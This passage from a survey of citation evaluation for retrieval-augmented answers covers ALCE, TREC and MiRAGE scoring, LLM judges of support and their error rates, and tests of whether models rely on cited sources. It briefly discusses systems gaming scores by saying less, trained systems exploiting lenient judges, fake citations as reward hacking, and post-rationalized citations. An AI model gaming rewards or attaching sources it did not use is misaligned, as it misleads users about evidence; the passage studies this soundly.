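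- **No support (0).** The segment supports none of the sentence, or the sentence has no citation.

Assessors judged only the first citation in each sentence, which greatly reduces their work. Weighted precision is the sum of the grades divided by the number of sentences with a citation. Weighted recall is the same sum divided by the number of all sentences. In the Harrison answer, A earns 1, B earns 0.5 and D earns 1, for a total of 2.5. Precision is 2.5/3, or 0.83, and recall is 2.5/4, or 0.625.

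A third version of precision applies the TREC grades to every citation. The table compares it with the other two.

| Sentence | Citation | Support from this citation alone | ALCE precision | TREC, first citation only | Graded, every citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Full | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | B | Partial | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | C | Partial | 1 | Not judged | 0.5 |
| 3 | D | Full | 1 | 1 | 1 |
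| 3 | E | None | 0 | Not judged | 0 |
| **Precision** | | | **4/5 = 0.80** | **2.5/3 = 0.83** | **3/5 = 0.60** |

Recall is lower at TREC (0.625) than under ALCE (0.75) because they score sentence 2 differently. ALCE evaluates B and C together and gives the sentence full credit, while a TREC assessor reads only B and gives the sentence half credit.

The precision scores of 0.80 and 0.83 are close because two differences in scoring nearly cancel out. TREC does not count the irrelevant citation E, which raises its score, but gives B only half credit, which lowers it.

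Grading all five citations counts E again and gives B and C half a point each. Precision falls to 0.60, although B and C together support everything in the sentence that cites them. This version penalizes a system for combining two sources when neither is enough alone.

The first-citation rule also makes the order of citations matter. If sentence 3 listed E before D, the TREC scores would drop to 0.50 for precision and 0.375 for recall, while ALCE's would stay the same. Any citations a system adds after the first, good or bad, don't change its TREC scores.

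TREC's two scores have the same numerator, so within a single answer

weighted recall = weighted precision × share of sentences with a citation.

Many runs had identical precision and recall because every sentence in them had a citation. The run grilllab-gpt45-gen had a precision of 0.51 and a recall of 0.31, which implies that only about 60 percent of its sentences had a citation.

### Sentence or subclaim?

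All of these scores treat the sentence as the unit, so splitting a sentence can change the result. Suppose a sentence states four facts and its citations support three. Under ALCE, its recall is 0. If the writer splits it into four sentences, one for each fact, and gives each the same citations, recall becomes 0.75, although the information and the sources are unchanged. TREC's half credit reduces the problem but gives the same 0.5 whether a source supports one of the four facts or three.

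*Seeing Through the MIRAGE* (Martin, Walden et al., 2025) argues that sentence scoring therefore rewards unnatural text made of short, single-fact sentences. In its framework, MiRAGE, a language model breaks each sentence into subclaims, small statements that a judge can check independently, and replaces words such as "he" with what they refer to. MiRAGE covers text, audio and video. Splitting claims is especially useful for audio and video because a judge can compare one small claim with one recording. Joining several long videos, as ALCE joins passages, would take too much computing.

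MiRAGE has its own versions of precision and recall. Citation precision is

CiteP = (1/|*C<sub>P</sub>*|) Σ s(*c<sub>i</sub>*, *D<sub>i</sub>*).

Here *C<sub>P</sub>* is the set of subclaims in the answer, *D<sub>i</sub>* is the set of documents cited by the sentence that contains subclaim *c<sub>i</sub>*, and *s* is the strength of support. Sentence 2 of the Harrison answer contains two subclaims, and the other sentences contain one each. Four of the five subclaims have support, which gives a score of 0.80 if the uncited subclaim scores zero.

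This score matches ALCE's precision only by coincidence. ALCE's precision drops by a fifth because citation E is irrelevant. MiRAGE's score drops by a fifth because sentence 4 has no citation, and E does not lower it because D supports the same subclaim. Although CiteP is called precision, it counts claims, as Liu and colleagues' recall does.

MiRAGE's citation recall, CiteR, starts from a reference list of facts that the answer should contain. A fact counts if a sentence in the answer states it and cites a document that also contains it. Suppose the reference list for the Harrison question has eight facts, including the five in the answer. The soundtrack fact doesn't count because it has no citation, so CiteR is 4/8, or 0.50. Unlike the recall scores of Liu and colleagues, ALCE and TREC, CiteR falls when an answer leaves out something important.

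Martin and colleagues also compare MiRAGE with ARGUE, an earlier framework that requires each citation by itself to support the sentence. Sentences 2 and 3 of the Harrison answer would both fail that test.

*Wyvern* (Motetti, Guandalino and colleagues, 2026) also uses the smaller unit, computing citation recall and precision on single-fact claims to avoid partial support. Splitting solves the problem for sentence 2, since B fully supports one half and C the other. It does not help with the claim that Harrison was 25 when the album came out. That is a single fact, but checking it may require one source for his date of birth and another for the release date. A judge who checks each source separately would then find no support in either.

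Splitting can also lose information. The sentence "Sales fell because the price rose" contains two events and a causal link. If the model lists only the events, a source that reports both without connecting them will seem to support the whole sentence. Liu and colleagues kept to sentences because, as they point out, linguists have no clear definition of a claim. Two people can easily agree on where a sentence ends, but a subclaim score depends on the model and instructions used to split the sentence.

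### Should uncited evidence count?

ALCE, TREC and the scores of Liu and colleagues consider only the sources an answer cites. In *CiteEval*, Xu and colleagues object that the quality of a citation also depends on what else the system retrieved. These scores give a weak source full credit if it supports the sentence, even when the system retrieved a better one and did not cite it. They can also give no credit to a source that supports only part of a sentence, even when the system retrieved nothing better and the citation would still help a reader.

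An alternative method shows the judge every retrieved passage, along with the question and the full answer. Annotators set aside statements that did not come from the retrieved passages. For each remaining statement, they propose changes to its citations and rate the citations from 1 to 5. Xu and colleagues collected these judgments for 1,200 answers from four models.

Annotators kept 67.8 percent of citations as they were. The other proposed changes, as shares of the same total, were:

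| Change | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Add missing evidence | 11.3 |
| Delete a misleading citation | 6.9 |
| Add a more credible source | 6.7 |
| Delete a redundant citation | 4.5 |
| Add a refinement | 1.4 |
| Delete a substandard citation | 1.3 |

The objection is correct, but it applies to the less common faults. Missing evidence and misleading citations make up 18.2 percent of the total, and a score based on cited passages can detect many of them. Changes to do with source quality make up about 8 percent.

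The objection is strongest when sources conflict. If a system retrieves two different figures for the same quantity and cites only one, a judge who reads only the cited passage will see nothing wrong.

CiteEval's automatic version correlated at 0.73 with the human ratings of individual statements, compared with 0.41 for ALCE-style recall. However, some advantage is expected because the raters followed CiteEval's own guidelines, which included redundancy and credibility as considerations. A single rating also combines several faults, so a 3 could mean that evidence is missing or that the source is poor. Reporting support and source quality separately would be more informative.

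Outside auditors usually cannot use this method, because commercial search engines show only the sources they cite. Xu and colleagues therefore also calculate a "Cited" score, which leaves out statements without citations. LongCite-9B, a model trained to write answers with citations, scored 0.84 on that basis, but 0.56 when uncited statements that needed a citation counted against it. Among the leading models, GPT-4o was ahead of Llama-3-70B on cited statements (0.95 against 0.93) but slightly behind on all statements that needed citations (0.90 against 0.91).

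### How saying less raises the score

A system can improve its precision by removing doubtful citations, and its recall by removing doubtful sentences. The next table shows the effect of both on the Harrison answer, scored by the rules of Liu and colleagues. The last column counts nuggets, the key facts a good answer should contain, from the same list of eight as before.

| Version of the answer | Precision | Recall | Nuggets covered |
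|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.80 | 0.75 | 5 of 8 |
| All sentences, but only citation A | 1.00 | 0.25 | 5 of 8 |
| Without sentence 4 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 4 of 8 |
| Sentence 1 only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 of 8 |

Recall can show that a system has removed citations but not that it has removed sentences, because it counts only the sentences still in the answer. An answer consisting of one well-supported sentence gets a perfect score on both measures, so evaluators also need a measure of completeness.

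Gao and colleagues tested this shortcut on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that each have several correct answers. They used the first two sentences of the top search result as the answer and cited that passage. Citation recall and precision were both 98.7 percent, but these answers contained only 18.9 percent of the correct short answers. ChatGPT, writing from five passages, had a citation recall of 73.6 percent and included 40.4 percent of the correct answers. The copied sentences also scored slightly higher than ChatGPT's on a measure of fluency, so that measure did not reveal the shortcut.

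TREC measures completeness with nuggets drawn from relevant documents. A nugget is "vital" if a good answer must contain it and "okay" if it is useful but not essential. The strict vital score is the share of vital nuggets that the answer states in full. In an example about sport, an answer fully stated one vital nugget, that athletes' pay is unequal and controversial. It only partly covered the other two, on national pride and business interests, so its strict vital score is 1/3.

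NIST's assessors graded support for 55 runs on 17 narratives. Weighted recall ranged from below 0.05 to 0.84, with a median of 0.41. Assessors also matched the answers from 20 of these runs to nuggets by hand, on 22 narratives. The table shows six of those 20 runs.

| Run | Support (weighted recall) | Vital nuggets |
|---|---|---|
| no-llm-refined | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| IDACCS-hybrid-gpt4-1 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
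| IDACCS-nugg-gpt-4-1 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Kun-Third | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| e5_monot5_searchR1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| uema2lab_base | 0.07 | 0.27 |

The run with the best support had the worst nugget score, and support was below the median for the run with the best nugget score. NIST's *Proceedings* (2025) lists no-llm-refined among the runs of Li and Yu, whose paper, *Submodular Evidence Selection for Grounded Answer Generation in TREC RAG 2025*, mentions a simple baseline that strings passages together. The run's name suggests that it used this approach. Text copied from a passage is easy to support with that passage, but it may answer little of the question.

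The trade-off between support and coverage appears among the stronger runs. None of the eight runs that covered at least 29 percent of vital nuggets had a support score above 0.48, and none of the four with a support score above 0.5 covered more than 21 percent. Across all 20 runs, the correlation between the two scores is weak, at about −0.1, because several runs did badly on both.

Liu and colleagues found a similar trade-off between precision and how useful an answer seemed. Bing Chat had the highest precision and the lowest rating for usefulness, while YouChat had the lowest precision and the highest rating. The correlation was −0.96, although it rests on only four systems. Liu and colleagues suggest copying as the cause. When they asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat closely paraphrased pages about biological evolution, so its citations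 supported its sentences but its answer did not address the question.

A completeness score cannot replace a support score either. The run uema2lab_base covered more vital nuggets than most of the 20 but had almost no support for its sentences. Preferences between reports cannot replace a support score either. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's entries for the next year's track, which allowed reports of up to 1,024 words. In tests before submission, a model chose the better report from each pair, but separate checks of citation support found weaknesses that these comparisons had missed. Citation quality was also the weakest of the six qualities the team graded, with an average of 0.17 out of 2 across its configurations built on OpenAI models.

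A system's average score can also rise when it declines hard questions. Suppose its citation recall averages 0.9 on 60 easy questions and 0.4 on 40 hard ones, for an overall average of 0.70. If it declines the hard ones, its average over the questions it answers rises to 0.90, although none of its answers has improved.

In the audit by Liu and colleagues, NeevaAI declined 22.7 percent of 1,450 queries, while the other three systems each declined fewer than 0.5 percent. NeevaAI had the second-highest recall on the queries it answered, 67.6 percent. If every declined query counted as zero, its recall would be roughly 52 percent, below Bing Chat's 58.7 percent. Liu and colleagues did not find that declining more queries led to better scores, and a zero is too harsh when no available source answers the query. Publishing the decline rate next to the average lets readers make that adjustment.

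## How far can automatic judges of support be trusted?

Citation precision and recall both depend on many decisions about whether a source supports a claim, and most evaluations use a model to make them. Such a judge ranks systems in roughly the same order as people do, but it is much less reliable on individual citations. Its mistakes are often mostly too strict or mostly too lenient, so two judges can give the same answers very different scores.

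### Two kinds of judge

An entailment classifier is a fairly small model trained on pairs of texts. It reads a source and a claim and assigns a probability to each of three outcomes: the source entails the claim, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). A fixed rule turns the probabilities into a verdict, for example "supported" if the probability of entailment is above one half. The ALCE benchmark uses a judge of this kind.

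The alternative is a general language model with a rubric, meaning written instructions that define the labels. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a sentence and a cited passage and asked it to label the support as full, partial or none. Their instructions suggested the "according to" test. An evaluator can change this judge's standard by editing the instructions, whereas a classifier needs a new threshold or new training.

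Classifiers accept only short inputs, so long sources are a problem for them. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) splits each document into segments of 512 tokens, selects those most relevant to the claim and runs the classifier on each. A citation counts as correct if any one segment entails the claim. This procedure misses evidence that is split across segments. If one segment gives George Harrison's year of birth and a later one gives his year of death, neither entails a sentence that states both. Reading only the start of a source is worse. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that it makes the apparent rate of unsupported citations several times higher.

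A language model can usually read a whole page at once, but it can judge only the text the evaluator supplies. In *CiteGuard*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o check citations that human authors had made in computer science papers. It accepted 16 to 17 percent of the correct citations when given abstracts, and 36 to 38 percent when given full texts. All of its errors were rejections of correct citations.

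When a claim needs two passages, the verdict depends on whether the judge is given them together. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a research agent with a language model as judge, joins all the snippets cited for a claim, as ALCE does. Thakur and colleagues gave GPT-4o one passage at a time, because informal trials with several passages had worked less well. With their method, a sentence that combines two sources can be rated as only partially supported.

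A classifier that scores passages separately also needs a rule for combining the results, and a bad rule can make the verdict wrong. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), the rule compared only entailment with contradiction and ignored neutral. For one claim, the classifier put 96 percent of the probability on neutral, so the remaining 4 percent decided the verdict. Of 1,025 claims with insufficient evidence, the system recognized only 47 and labeled 447 as supported and 531 as contradicted. For most of these misjudged claims, the classifier had put over 90 percent on neutral, so the errors came largely from the rule.

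Suppose a source dates an album to November 1968 and the answer says October 1968. A good classifier assigns most of its probability to contradiction, even though almost every word in the two texts matches. If the judge is a language model, the rubric can specify how much one wrong detail matters. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tell the judge to look for the specific numbers and dates in the source, and to fail a claim if they are missing or different. The rubric in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) calls a statement fully supported if "most information" in it comes from the source. A long sentence with one wrong month could pass under that wording. It would not meet TREC's definition of full support, which requires all of the information to match. The rubric also needs a rule for rounding, because otherwise the judge has no basis for deciding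 whether 48 percent is an acceptable report of 48.3.

### GPT-4o and NIST's assessors

Thakur and colleagues compared GPT-4o's support labels with those of NIST's assessors on nearly 11,000 sentences from 45 submissions and 36 topics. The assessors worked from scratch on 22 topics, and on the other 14 they saw GPT-4o's label and could change it. With three labels to choose from, the assessors and GPT-4o agreed on 56 percent of sentences in the first group and 72 percent in the second.

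Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how far two judges exceed it:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Given how often the assessors and GPT-4o used each of the three labels, they would agree about 34 percent of the time by chance. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement, is therefore (0.56 − 0.34)/(1 − 0.34), or about 0.33, for the labels assigned from scratch. It is about 0.57 for the edited labels.

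Partial support caused most of the trouble. The published percentages for the 22 topics give this breakdown:

| GPT-4o's label | Share of sentences | Assessor chose the same label |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 46% | 66% of the time |
| Partial support | 36% | 33% of the time |
| No support | 18% | 76% of the time |

In about five of every six disagreements, either the human assessor or GPT-4o had chosen partial support. GPT-4o was more generous overall, and the most common disagreement, at 15.1 percent of all sentences, was GPT-4o choosing partial support where the assessor found no support.

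The judges' scores agreed more closely when averaged over many sentences. Thakur and colleagues ranked the submissions by each judge's scores and found Kendall's *τ* above 0.79, which means the two rankings put about nine of every ten pairs of systems in the same order. The model is therefore more reliable for choosing between two quite different systems than for checking whether a single citation is sound.

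### Who was right when they disagreed?

An independent reader then judged 537 of the disputed sentences from scratch. On topics that the assessors had also judged from scratch, the reader agreed with GPT-4o 51 percent of the time and with the assessor 31 percent. On the edited topics, the figures were 52 and 37 percent.

The assessors made some plain errors. One sentence said that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated. The assessor marked it as unsupported, although the passage gave both ages as 19. Another sentence said that Swift began dating Harry Styles soon after a breakup, and the assessor marked it as fully supported, although the passage did not establish this. Thakur and colleagues suspect that people sometimes overlook text in the middle of a passage or rely on what they already know. GPT-4o mistakenly treated police and security specialists as the same thing,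 overlooked the ends of sentences, and judged that passages partially supported a claim when they only shared a theme with it.

As a rough estimate, if the independent reader was always right, and the label was also right whenever the assessor and GPT-4o agreed, the assessors would have been right on about 70 percent of the from-scratch sentences (56 + 0.31 × 44) and GPT-4o on about 78 percent. Both assumptions are generous, and the independent reader's labels are only one more person's opinion. That reader labelled half of the disputed sentences as fully supported, whereas the assessors' most frequent label was no support and GPT-4o's was partial support. Still, a test that treats one person's labels as correct will count some of the model's correct answers as errors. Using the majority view of several people, as Rashkin and colleagues did, is more reliable.

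The rise from 56 to 72 percent may reflect anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a suggestion. The assessors could have accepted GPT-4o's label whenever it seemed plausible, particularly in borderline cases. On the labels they changed, the independent reader sided with GPT-4o more often than with them, which would be unlikely if they had changed only clear mistakes. The topics also differed between the two conditions, so easier sentences could account for part of the rise. To separate the two explanations, people could judge the same sentences with and without suggestions, some of which would be deliberately wrong.

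### What a high agreement figure can hide

Two judges can give nearly the same average score while disagreeing about individual answers. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a study of a chatbot for university policies, human raters gave the chatbot's answers an average groundedness of 1.63 out of 2 and GPT-5.4 gave them 1.67, but agreement on individual answers, measured by kappa, was only 0.40.

Percentage agreement can also be high just because one label is common. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports that its procedure for detecting made-up references matched hand-checked labels on 96 percent of 50 citations. But 88 percent of them were real, so a judge that always answered "real" would have matched 88 percent of the labels.

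Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because models can share errors. For *L-MARS* (2025), a legal research system, models from two companies labeled 57 claims and agreed with a kappa of 0.68. When a person checked 65 claims without seeing the model's labels, agreement between the person and the model fell below the minimum the developers had set in advance. On the disputed TREC sentences, Llama 3.1 also agreed with GPT-4o far more than with the assessors.

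### Do models overlook their own errors?

Evaluators often use the same model to write answers and to judge them, and it may be lenient toward its own work. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, tested for this by planting known errors. For each question, they changed one fact in every passage that stated it. In one example, they changed a 48 percent rise in attendance at women's professional basketball games to 35 percent. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote answers from the altered passages. The same three models then judged every answer against the original passages, without being told what had changed. An answer that repeated the 35 percent figure therefore contradicted the judge's evidence.

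The main analysis covers 275 questions. The table shows the percentage of planted errors that each judge caught in the answers that had adopted them.

| Judge | In GPT's answers | In Grok's answers | In Gemini's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.1 | 81.6 | 83.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 77.8 | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86.4 | 85.0 | 90.6 |

Comparing a judge's score on its own answers with its score on the others' would mix up leniency and difficulty, since some models' errors are easier to spot. Selvam and Ghosh instead compared judges on the same answer *a*:

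Δ<sub>*a*</sub> = (1 if the writer's own model flags the answer, otherwise 0) − (average of the same value for the other two judges).

On answers with a planted error, the average difference was −3.8 percentage points for GPT, −3.7 for Grok and +6.0 for Gemini. Gemini caught the most errors in every model's answers, so its positive figure does not show that it is harsher on its own. Averaging over all three models largely cancels these differences in strictness and gives −0.5 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2.7 to +1.7. The judges therefore showed no general tendency to miss more errors in their own model's answers. They missed about one in six planted errors, regardless of which model wrote the answer.

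Among answers that had avoided the planted error, judges flagged those written by their own model 4.3 points less often, with an interval from 2.0 to 6.6. Selvam and Ghosh reject two apparent explanations, leniency and fewer false alarms, because their label recorded only whether an answer repeated the planted error, while the judges had been asked to report any factual error. When a person reviewed 25 flags that had counted as false alarms, 22 pointed to some other real error, two exposed a wrong label and one was unclear.

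That review does not fully rule out that judges favor their own model's answers. If most of the flags are correct, a judge that raises fewer of them on its own model's answers may be missing real errors. To settle this, researchers would have to check the answers that other judges flagged but the model that wrote them passed. A judge built into the system it scores raises a separate problem, because the system can then adjust its output to that judge.

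### False alarms in legal briefs

A judge that catches most bad citations can still raise many false alarms. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) built a test from 1,300 legal excerpts, most of them from real appeal briefs. They inserted five kinds of error: cases that do not exist, mismatched case names, wrong page numbers, altered quotations and misstated holdings. The checkers could search legal databases and the web. Here, recall is the share of errors that a checker finds, and precision is the share of its warnings that are right.

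GPT-5 had a recall of 84.4 percent and an *F*<sub>1</sub> of 55.0 percent. Because *F*<sub>1</sub> is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, these two figures determine the precision:

precision = *F*<sub>1</sub> × recall / (2 × recall − *F*<sub>1</sub>) = 0.550 × 0.844 / (1.688 − 0.550) = 0.408.

About 59 percent of the warnings were therefore false alarms. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 had a different balance of precision (76.1 percent) and recall (62.8 percent).

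Access to sources explains some of the errors. The test contained 132 genuine citations that could not be found in the free database CourtListener. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9 percent of these as fabricated. GPT-5 flagged 25.0 percent, because it more often checked other sources first. Many free copies of court opinions lack page numbers, and GPT-5 found only 52.8 percent of page-number errors, compared with 83.2 percent of misstated holdings. A few of the apparent false alarms exposed real citation errors, more than ten in all, in briefs that lawyers had filed before 2022.

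Precision also depends on how common errors are. Roughly a quarter of the citations in the full dataset were bad. If only 5 percent were, and GPT-5 caught errors and raised false alarms at the same rates, its precision would fall from 41 to about 10 percent. A lawyer would then have to check about ten warnings, on average, to find one real error.

### Why the direction of error matters

Sensitivity and specificity together describe a judge's errors better than a single number does. Sensitivity is the share of supported citations that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of unsupported citations that it rejects. Goo and colleagues measured both for five judges on 208 claim-passage pairs from SciFact, a set of scientific claims with human labels.

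| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B, a small model trained to check citations | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| The judge from OpenScholar, a research agent | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| RAGAS, an evaluation toolkit | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| DeBERTa, an entailment classifier | 0.25 | 0.97 |

When the judges scored the same set of answers from AI research systems, the share of citations rated unsupported ranged from about 3 percent with the most lenient judge to as much as 18 percent with the strictest. In a closer comparison of AttrScore, DeBERTa and GPT-4o, 60 to 80 percent of the citations that one judge flagged as unsupported were passed by another. The three were about equally good at giving supported claims higher scores than unsupported ones. They differed mainly in the score they required for a pass, which an evaluator can change.

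The direction of error matters even more when the judge supplies a training reward. In reinforcement learning, a judge scores a system's answers, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Leung and colleagues tested eight models as judges for such training, using one long report with 624 pairs of claims and citations. They had edited about 60 percent of the claims to introduce errors, such as calling the Taylor series a finite sum when the cited textbook describes it as infinite. Six models proposed the reference labels, and a person reviewed them all and settled disagreements.

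On factual support, the judges' *F*<sub>1</sub> scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, and the differences were within the margin of error, but judges with nearly equal scores made opposite mistakes. The counts below are calculated from the published rates, with 115 supported and 509 unsupported pairs.

| Judge | *F*<sub>1</sub> | Supported citations rejected | Unsupported citations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
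| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.67 | 21 of 115 | about 71 of 509 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.65 | 54 of 115 | about 12 of 509 |

A system trained with the more lenient judge would sometimes be rewarded for bad citations, and it could learn to produce the kinds that the judge accepts. A system trained with the stricter judge would receive no reward for nearly half of its good citations. Leung and colleagues warn that it might then learn to hedge its claims or cite less. They did not train any systems, so these effects are predictions.

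The judges rejected at least 86 percent of even the subtlest edits. Leung and colleagues conclude that wrongful rejection is the bigger problem, and the rates for most judges support this. The test is limited because it uses a single document and two of the eight judges had helped to propose the labels. The most expensive judge cost 49 times as much as the cheapest but had no clear advantage on factual support.

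Upadhyay and colleagues report that GPT-OSS-120B also produced the automatic support labels for the 2025 TREC track. The instructions there were different, so its tendency to reject good citations may not carry over, but this kind of error is worth checking for.

### Correcting a measured rate

If an evaluator knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity, the measured support rate can be corrected. A judge accepts most of the supported citations and some of the unsupported ones, so

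measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60, and accepts 80 percent of a system's citations. The true rate is

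(0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73.

Of 1,000 citations, 727 are supported, and the judge accepts 691 of those. It also accepts 109 of the 273 unsupported ones, for a total of 800 accepted.

With the two error rates reversed, so that sensitivity is 0.60 and specificity 0.95, the judge would accept only 45 percent of the same citations. The raw rate is too high whenever the true rate is below

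(1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity),

and too low above it. That threshold is 89 percent for the lenient judge and 11 percent for the strict one, so one flatters nearly every realistic system and the other understates it. Both judges also shrink differences. The gap between two systems shows up multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.55 here, so a true improvement of 10 points looks like 5.5.

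Estimating sensitivity and specificity requires a calibration set, a sample of citations that both people and the judge have labeled. The corrected rate is less certain than the raw one because it also depends on estimates from that sample. If the 80 percent comes from 1,000 citations, and the calibration set has 100 supported and 100 unsupported citations, the variance formula of Lee and colleagues gives a 95 percent interval of about 64 to 81 percent. The uncorrected interval, 78 to 82 percent, is misleadingly narrow. A larger calibration set or a better judge narrows the corrected interval.

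*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the method. GPT-5.4 decided whether points from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with human labels, its sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968. The study used these values to correct results for 65,704 pairs, assuming that both values were constant across all the pairs.

### Where the correction breaks down

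That assumption can fail badly. DeBERTa accepted at least 82 percent of the citations in the agents' answers that Goo and colleagues tested. Putting 0.82 into the formula with DeBERTa's SciFact values gives (0.82 + 0.97 − 1)/(0.25 + 0.97 − 1), a true support rate of about 360 percent. A judge that accepts only a quarter of supported citations could not accept 82 percent of any sample, so DeBERTa must behave differently on SciFact than on the agents' answers. In a related test, Goo and colleagues set a threshold that caught 90 percent of unsupported citations when the wrong passages were easy to recognize, but the same threshold caught only 37 percent of the harder cases in SciFact.

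Reusing one calibration for two systems can reverse their ranking. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 on both systems, but a specificity of 0.60 on system A and 0.80 on system B, because B's errors are easier to see. If the true rates of support are 70 percent for A and 75 percent for B, the judge's estimates are 78.5 and 76.3 percent. Correcting both with A's values gives 70 percent for A and 66 percent for B, so the better system still looks worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found such a reversal in real data from a test of academic knowledge. The remedy is to label a sample of each system's output, which takes more labeling.

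The formula is also unstable when sensitivity and specificity add to little more than 1, because it then divides by a number close to zero. In Fiedler's biology questions, one judge's sum exceeded 1 by only 0.09 for one of the models. At that level, a one-point error in the measured rate becomes an error of about 11 points in the corrected rate. The calibration must also use the same unit as the score. A judge's sensitivity on whole answers can't be used to correct a rate for single claims, a mismatch that *Catching One in Five* (2026) acknowledges in its own illustration. That study also warns that when an insensitive judge reports no errors, we learn almost nothing about how many there are.

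Even a perfect correction only reproduces the standard of the people who labeled the calibration set. On the TREC topics judged from scratch, GPT-4o marked 46 percent of sentences as fully supported, and the assessors marked 41 percent. Correcting GPT-4o's rate against the assessors' labels therefore gives 41 percent. The independent reader, who marked half of the disputed sentences as fully supported, would probably have put the rate above 50 percent.

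## Did the system use the source it cites?

Even a perfect judge of support can show only that a source agrees with a claim, not that the system used the source. If a model writes "Berlin" from memory and cites a page that happens to agree, the result looks the same as an answer taken from that page. Researchers tell the two apart by changing what the model reads and checking whether the answer or the citation changes.

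### Reliance and post-rationalization

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions:

- The cited document is among those the system retrieved.
- The document supports the statement.
- The document had a causal effect on the statement.

The causal condition separates faithfulness from support. A model violates it when it produces an answer first and then attaches a source that fits, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. The citation may still be correct. Other researchers use "faithfulness" to mean support alone, so a published faithfulness score may not measure whether the model relied on the source.

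Researchers can test what the definition implies, even though the causal effect is not visible in the answer. If they change the relevant facts in the cited document, the model should change its statement or use other evidence. If they add irrelevant text elsewhere and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too.

In 2024, Wallat and colleagues tested how adding irrelevant text to documents affected the citations of Cohere's Command R+. They took short statements from the model's answers, such as "Emperor penguin", pasted each into a document that the model had not cited for it, and asked the question again. The model cited the altered document in 57 percent of cases if it was relevant but previously uncited, 55 percent if the model had already cited it for something else, and 12 percent if it was chosen at random. The experiment had no control run to measure how often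 the model would have cited those documents without the added text.

### The planting probe and its control

In September 2026, Khan and Bhuyan repeated the experiment with a control. Their main version has four steps:

1. **Answer.** Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, answers a question from five retrieved passages and ends each sentence with exactly one citation.
2. **Plant.** A script copies four consecutive words from one of those sentences and adds them to the end of a passage that the answer did not cite. The passage that the model did cite stays in place.
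3. **Rerun.** The model answers the same question from the altered passages.
4. **Check.** A script finds the new sentence that best matches the old one and records whether it cites the doctored passage.

This is how the citation for Heath Ledger's role as the Joker moved to a Batman cartoon. To find out how much the planted words contributed, Khan and Bhuyan subtract the rate from a run without them:

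attributable rate = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | nothing planted).

In this version, the second term must be zero, because removing the four words restores the original input. The model always chooses the most probable next token, so it repeats its original answer, which did not cite that passage.

| Question set | Citations that moved | Attributable rate | 95% interval |
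|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (real search queries) | 52 of 371 | 14.0% | 10.4–17.8% |
| QAMPARI (questions with many answers) | 29 of 319 | 9.1% | 6.2–12.0% |
| HAGRID (information-seeking questions) | 64 of 433 | 14.8% | 11.8–18.2% |
| RAGTruth (questions on web text) | 25 of 864 | 2.9% | 1.8–3.9% |

On NQ and HAGRID, pasting in four words moved about one citation in seven. The rate was lower on RAGTruth, which has web passages instead of Wikipedia articles and longer answers, but Khan and Bhuyan cannot tell which difference explains this. A rate measured on one set of questions therefore can't be assumed to hold for the same model on another.

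All four rates are far below the 57 percent for Command R+, but the two studies used different models, prompts and planted words. Wallat and colleagues also counted only reruns in which the old statement reappeared. Khan and Bhuyan dropped that filter because the four words appeared in 60 to 74 percent of answers even when nobody had planted them.

### Why one raw rate was an artefact

A second version plants the words in a passage that the answer already cites for a different sentence. If any citation of that passage counts, the raw rate is 79 to 90 percent, depending on the question set. This does not by itself show post-rationalization, because the control rate, measured without the planted words, is 100 percent. The script selects only passages that the original answer cites, and the model cites every one of them again.

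On RAGTruth, for example, the model cited the passage in 558 of 623 cases with the planted words and in all 623 without them. The attributable rate is 89.6 − 100 = −10.4 percentage points. Planting the words could not have raised the citation rate, because it was already 100 percent without them.

Counting only citations attached to the planted claim gives a more sensible result. On RAGTruth, 67 of 623 claims cite the doctored passage, compared with 1 of 623 in the control, which gives an attributable rate of 10.6 percent. The other three sets have too few questions of this type for a reliable estimate.

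### Agents rewarded for correct answers

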